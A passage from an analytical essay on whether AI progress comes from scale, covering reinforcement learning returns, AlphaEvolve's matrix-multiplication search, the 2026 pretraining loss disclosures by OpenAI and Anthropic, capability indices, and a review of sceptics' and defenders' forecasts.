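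Part of the dispute is about what counts as sharpening. A language model gives every possible string some probability, however small, so any learning could qualify. Qu notes that a limited number of samples can't distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one. The practical question is whether training can make a previously unreachable solution reachable within a feasible number of attempts. Sun's experiment shows that it can, provided that the training supplies stepping stones.

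### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Even if reinforcement learning can create abilities, it may take too much computation to improve models much further. In October 2025 Toby Ord, who had earlier stressed the poor returns on pretraining, compared two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculated that at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much training computation. A chart for the next model, o3, fitted this estimate.

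Ord attributed most of the improvement in reasoning models to longer reasoning. In one comparison, training improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but it also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved them much more. Unlike the one-time cost of training, a company bears the cost of longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

The early gains took little extra computation because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total computation for training by only 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching the effect of 100 times more pretraining would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, and concluded that scaling reinforcement learning would soon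 stop producing gains for little extra computation.

One reason for the inefficiency is that a reward gives the model little information. In pretraining, a text of 10,000 tokens provides a correct answer at every position. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single reward for being right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the reward carries about 0.0015 bits on average.

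Critics replied that the evidence was thin, since some of the charts had no numbers on their axes, and that better training methods could change the slope. Others doubted Ord's premise that larger pretraining runs had stopped paying off. Chen's finding that most updates go to problems the model can already solve gives some support to the argument about training methods. If so, the poor returns partly reflect inefficient training, much as Kaplan's fixed training settings distorted the early scaling laws. Frontier models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote, although that alone doesn't show which kind of computation was responsible.

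Ord's division between training and longer reasoning is also blurry. A model that can't notice its mistakes gains little from writing more, so the ability to use a long chain of thought depends on training. But Ord's argument does show that the success of reasoning models is weak evidence for scaling parameters and text.

### Evolution guided by a language model

A system can also search for a solution without changing the model's weights. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. It keeps a collection of programs and shows some of the better ones to a model, which proposes changes. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the system adds promising ones to the collection. This resembles Lehman and Stanley's evolutionary search, except that a model trained on a lot of code replaces most of the random mutation.

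One of its results concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Suppose the top row of the first matrix is a, b and the right-hand column of the second is f, h. The top right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method calculates two other products instead:

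P = a × (f − h)

Q = (a + b) × h

P + Q = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh

The products P and Q both contain the unwanted term ah, which cancels when they are added. This entry still takes two multiplications. The saving comes from reusing P and Q in other entries, and it appears only when all seven products are used together. Someone who improved one entry at a time would have no reason to introduce ah.

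AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 64. Strassen's method uses 49, because it treats each matrix as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks and takes 7 multiplications at each of the two levels. AlphaEvolve's method also works on blocks, so the saving grows with size. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided six times into a 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks, so the method uses (48/49)^6, or about 88%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. It isn't necessarily faster on a computer, where additions and moving data also take time.

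The language models rewrote a program that searches for such methods numerically from random starting points, rather than writing down the 48 products themselves. The evaluator scored each version of the program by the smallest number of multiplications it reached and by how often it got there. Scoring how often matters because a program that reaches 49 more reliably is an improvement even if it has not yet reached 48. A score based only on breaking the record would have been zero until a program reached 48, like the reward for a problem that a model never solves.

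The final answer is easy to check by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they add up to the right 16 entries, so thousands of bad proposals waste only computation. Without a reliable check, the search has no basis for selecting proposals, and a score that rewards the wrong thing can mislead it, as closeness misled the robots. This limits the method to problems whose solutions a program can evaluate. Mathematics and code contain many such problems, but no program can reliably check much of what an educated adult does, such as judging whether an argument is fair.

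Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can also work together. *CALM* evolves algorithms with a language model and trains the model with GRPO during the search, so the results change the model's weights as well as the collection of programs.

### Whether this computation counts as scaling

Reinforcement learning and search both turn more computation into better results, as in Sutton's bitter lesson, and Amodei counts reinforcement learning as part of the scaling hypothesis. If the hypothesis is defined this broadly, the success of reasoning models and of AlphaEvolve is evidence for it.

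The evidence is mixed on the narrower claim that larger networks and more data are enough. Size clearly helps if it raises the chance of a first success. If that chance is too low, the later stages have nothing to work with, so pretraining at scale may be necessary for discovery. But in Sun's experiment, the same 4-billion-parameter network went from finding no solutions to finding all of them after a change in rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh got past a barrier by adding easier problems, and AlphaEvolve needed an evaluator that people had designed for the task.

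A defender of the narrow claim could reply that a large enough base model would solve the same problems without these additions. Researchers could test this by measuring pass@k on new kinds of puzzle for base models of several sizes, before any reinforcement learning. If success rates rise steadily with size, the extra training may just use less compute to reach what scale would have reached anyway. If they stay at zero while a small model trained with the right rewards succeeds, the base models lacked something other than size. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 had some success on their medium puzzles while the other models they tried scored close to zero. But GPT-5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of that training.

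## What the progress of frontier models owes to scale

Until November 2026 the leading laboratories kept their models' loss secret, so outsiders could see abilities improve but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both companies measured loss before reinforcement learning, so anyone can now compare models that had similar loss at that stage but different training afterwards.

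### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

The figures appeared in an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that other techniques mostly harness it. OpenAI tested each base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining, on code from its own codebase that it had held back from training. Two Chinese articles give the numbers, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

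| Model | Loss on held-out code | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column expresses the loss as a probability, e^(−loss). This probability is a geometric mean over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict.

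Pretraining loss hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates frontier AI, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

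Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. According to 虎嗅网, new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and at a loss of about 0.76 they began to solve one after another. Du and colleagues found a similar threshold for examination questions, but their models had only been pretrained. OpenAI's recent models had far more reinforcement learning than its early ones, so the lower loss may not explain the new abilities.

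Pachocki expects another jump somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, though nobody knows what it will consist of. At the recent rate, OpenAI's unreleased model is about two and a half to four months away from that range. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin called this kind of forecast unfalsifiable, because it specifies no ability that could fail to appear. A second forecast, that deep learning research may speed up abruptly around 2027, is easier to check.

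The chart has a more basic limitation as a test of the scaling hypothesis, because OpenAI plotted loss against the date, while a scaling law relates loss to computation. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) welcomes the data as proof that pretraining still works, but also asks for the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, readers can't tell whether a lower loss came from a larger run, better text or a better algorithm.

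### Why the loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation is a backlog of research and computing power. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining runs during those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply all the delayed research and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is certainly true.

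This account explains both the flat years and the steep fall. If OpenAI wasn't running larger pretraining jobs successfully, the flat part of its curve isn't evidence that scaling had stopped working. The exception, GPT-4.5, was larger than GPT-4o and had a lower loss, as the scaling laws predict. But the backlog includes both scale and two years of research, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

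AI may also have helped researchers find better algorithms faster. Some researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra credited key ideas to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. These anecdotes don't show how long the ideas would have taken without Codex.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a piece of code that used to make 100 tokens now makes 95, a model that predicts it exactly as well as before has the same total loss, say 91 nats, but its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. Such a change could have hidden real progress in 2024, but it would not explain the steep fall two years later unless the tokenizer changed again.

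Ord's other worry was that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of publicly downloadable models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material. The three measurements agreed closely, so testing on code probably makes little difference, at least for those models.

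### Anthropic's curve and its training budgets

Anthropic's figures offer an independent check. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, is now the company's chief science officer, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss of its models in reply to Pachocki. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

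| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, though much less. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model with a loss of 0.250. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months to November, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. The true change may be smaller, because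 the last point is an internal model that customers have not yet received.

Loss fell faster in the same year at two companies with different test data, so the acceleration is unlikely to be purely an artefact. The other company's acceleration was only twofold, which suggests that much of OpenAI's sevenfold ratio reflects how little its loss moved before 2026.

Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 laws and now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Outsiders had assumed much more. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI had estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that training compute was growing four to five times a year. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If training compute had grown fourfold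 each year from there, it would have reached about 2.6 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, more than 25 times McCandlish's upper limit.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability, so total training computation is a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it wants legislators to lower the legal thresholds for what counts as a frontier model. Still, the people who made the disclosure know the actual budgets.

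This progress still involved scale. A budget of 10^26 operations is about 170 times what was used to train Chinchilla. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much of the growth in computation seems to have moved from the final training run to the work around it. Anthropic improved its models without much larger runs, but this doesn't show that much larger runs would have failed.

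### Equal loss and unequal ability

The clearest separation of causes comes from OpenAI models that had nearly the same pretraining loss. Anthropic scored them on its index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than either but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Ord's earlier argument implies that a large part of that gain came from the longer reasoning that such training makes useful. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

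This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared models that had only been pretrained. Kaplan now treats loss as a lower bound on what a model can do. A well-pretrained model will be at least fairly capable, but its loss doesn't set an upper limit on what later training can add.

Ivanov estimated the yearly size of that addition from 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (with a margin of error from 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss.

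Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the closed laboratories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, about 27 points above o3, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier. If the result does carry over, later training would account for roughly 11 of those points and better pretraining for the other 16.

A split like this can't be exact, because a better base model also makes reinforcement learning more effective, and an additive formula has to assign that joint gain to one side or the other. The 16 points for better pretraining would also include the effect of everything that lowers the loss, such as cleaner text or a better optimiser, as well as larger models.

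### Better text and better recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining came from the data and how much from the model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser and training settings. They took a published recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

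With 10^19 operations per model, the newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 44-fold over six years. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a better recipe did not need a particular corpus to be effective.

"Data" here seems to refer more to the quality of the text than to its quantity. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a network of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The 2019 corpus already contained about 9 billion tokens, so a model of that size would not have run out of text in either year. The gain would have to come from what the text contained and how carefully people had filtered it. The narrow form of the scaling hypothesis does not explain such a gain.

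Patel and Han warn against applying their ratio to frontier models, which use up to ten million times as much computation. Bad text harms a small network more because the network has little capacity. A large one can absorb a great deal of mediocre text, and strict filtering would force it to repeat the same text many times. Recipes probably also matter more at large scale. Patel and Han think the main achievement of architecture research was making big runs possible, by stopping gradients from exploding and memory from running out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, and an experiment at 10^19 operations would miss most of such a gain.

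So the measured 3.7-fold saving may understate the contribution of better recipes, and part of the apparent effect of scale at the frontier depends on recipes that made the scale usable.

### Two changes of pace in the capability indices

Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. In another, it found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

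OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at that time, so larger and better pretraining can't explain OpenAI's share of the first acceleration. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, though the estimated start of the acceleration is five months before the first of them came out. Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models is also a little unfair, because after 2024 the leading companies put their best efforts into reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that several changes happened within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, and that it can't fully separate their effects with its data.

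An index built on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. If that explains the difference, the first acceleration was real but narrower than the main index suggests.

The distance between two scores on a capability index depends on the statistical model used to calculate them, as it does on an intelligence test. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 170 to 180. A bend in the index's trend line can therefore come from the choice of benchmarks as well as from a change in how fast AI models are improving.

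In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress had changed a second time. According to 虎嗅网, it found that the general ability of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's researchers thought that AI's help with research was probably an important cause, but they could not rule out others. A company that had fallen behind might be catching up, and one unusually large model can produce a jump that doesn't recur with the next model.

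This time pretraining improved too, but METR found that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores had sped up far less than the fall in its loss. METR's measurements of time horizons also support this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, says that METR revised this to about 3.5 months for recent models. METR's figure in November was 3.6 months, so the pace hardly changed during a year in which OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because METR had moved to harder tasks by November.

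### What the models could do in autumn 2026

These disputes are about the causes and rate of progress. The results clearly show that models have become much more capable. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

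On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for more than 150 years. The proof came with about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and the community that maintains Lean confirmed it the next day. The announcement followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October.

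Such results are strong evidence against the idea that these systems only combine familiar shortcuts. The training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a checker that examines every step would reject an argument that only sounded right. Whatever mixture of heuristics and algorithms the models use, they have gone beyond anything people had written down in this field.

Ability remains uneven, however. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a training run but only 25% when writing code that serves models to users. For general intelligence in the sense used here, exceptional skill at proofs does not make up for weakness elsewhere. Mathematics is also the field where reinforcement learning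 has the most reliable rewards.

### What sceptics and defenders predicted

People often conflate two claims when they argue about scaling. The first is the scaling hypothesis, that scaling alone suffices. The second is that current methods, including reinforcement learning, long reasoning and whatever else the laboratories use, will stall. A person can reject both, but many well-known sceptics gave good reasons against the first and then predicted that current methods would stall.

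In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, like the trend of ever smaller transistors, and that the measures which improved with size did not capture real comprehension. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. The title was wrong as a forecast, since ability rose faster in the following four years than before. In November 2024 Marcus wrote that language models had reached diminishing returns, and OpenAI's pretraining curve was indeed almost flat then, but it started falling again just over a year later. The hybrid idea has fared better. Models now routinely write programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools, although a neural network still generates the ideas.

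When you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that no text explains this, and that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. Within about a year, models trained on text correctly predicted that the object would move. LeCun later argued that a model that writes one token at a time must go wrong, because the chance of an error-free answer shrinks exponentially with length. That follows only if errors are independent and the model can't correct them. A task that takes a person 27 hours involves many thousands of tokens, so models that complete one evidently recover from mistakes.

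LeCun proposes that machines should learn models of the physical world from video and other sensory data. The failed predictions don't refute this proposal, and success at mathematics and code is weak evidence about whether text is enough to learn physical skills.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has the strongest record on the narrow question of whether scale alone would be enough. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Chollet designed the puzzles so that memorised knowledge would not solve them. Larger language models made very slow progress, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation per puzzle. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and wrote that nobody could have achieved it by training a bigger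 version of the same architecture on more data. The loss figures published two years later support that reading, because the released o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading advocate of scaling, said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research, and doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He expected the prevailing approach to keep improving for some time and then stop. His emphasis on research fits what Kaplan and McCandlish have since disclosed about Anthropic's budgets. His prediction that the approach will stop improving has no support yet, and pretraining itself sped up within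 months of the interview.

Rich Sutton objected that language models imitate people and have no goals of their own, so they can't learn from the consequences of what they do. He and David Silver predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems would come to learn mainly from their own experience. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came from a step in that direction, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. Sutton also doubted that a language model was a good place to start, but the evidence is against him on this, because the most successful systems all began with pretraining on human text.

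The defenders of scale have predicted the pace of progress better than they have explained its causes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That date is still ahead, but OpenAI's 46% suggests the forecast was far more realistic than most people thought at the time. However, the forecast relied on more than size. It gave better algorithms as much weight as growing computation, and separately counted gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and reason at length.

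Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The Riemann proof meets that standard, but only in mathematics. Raschka insisted throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing. OpenAI's chart supports that claim for 2026, but for the company's main models in 2025 it shows something very like a plateau, even if the reason was that OpenAI had not managed to train larger ones.

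None of these defenders tested Branwen's strong position that a scalable architecture only has to be made larger. A fair test would have scaled up GPT-3's recipe to 2026 budgets, with the same objective and the same kind of data. No company did this, because changing the data and adding reinforcement learning gave better results for the money. That choice is some evidence that scaling alone is less efficient, but it doesn't settle whether scaling alone would have been enough.

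Marcus has one outstanding prediction with clear terms. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing long programs without bugs and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage named the tasks in advance, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommended, but didn't restrict how anyone builds the system. The outcome will therefore help show whether current methods stall, but not whether scale alone would have been enough.
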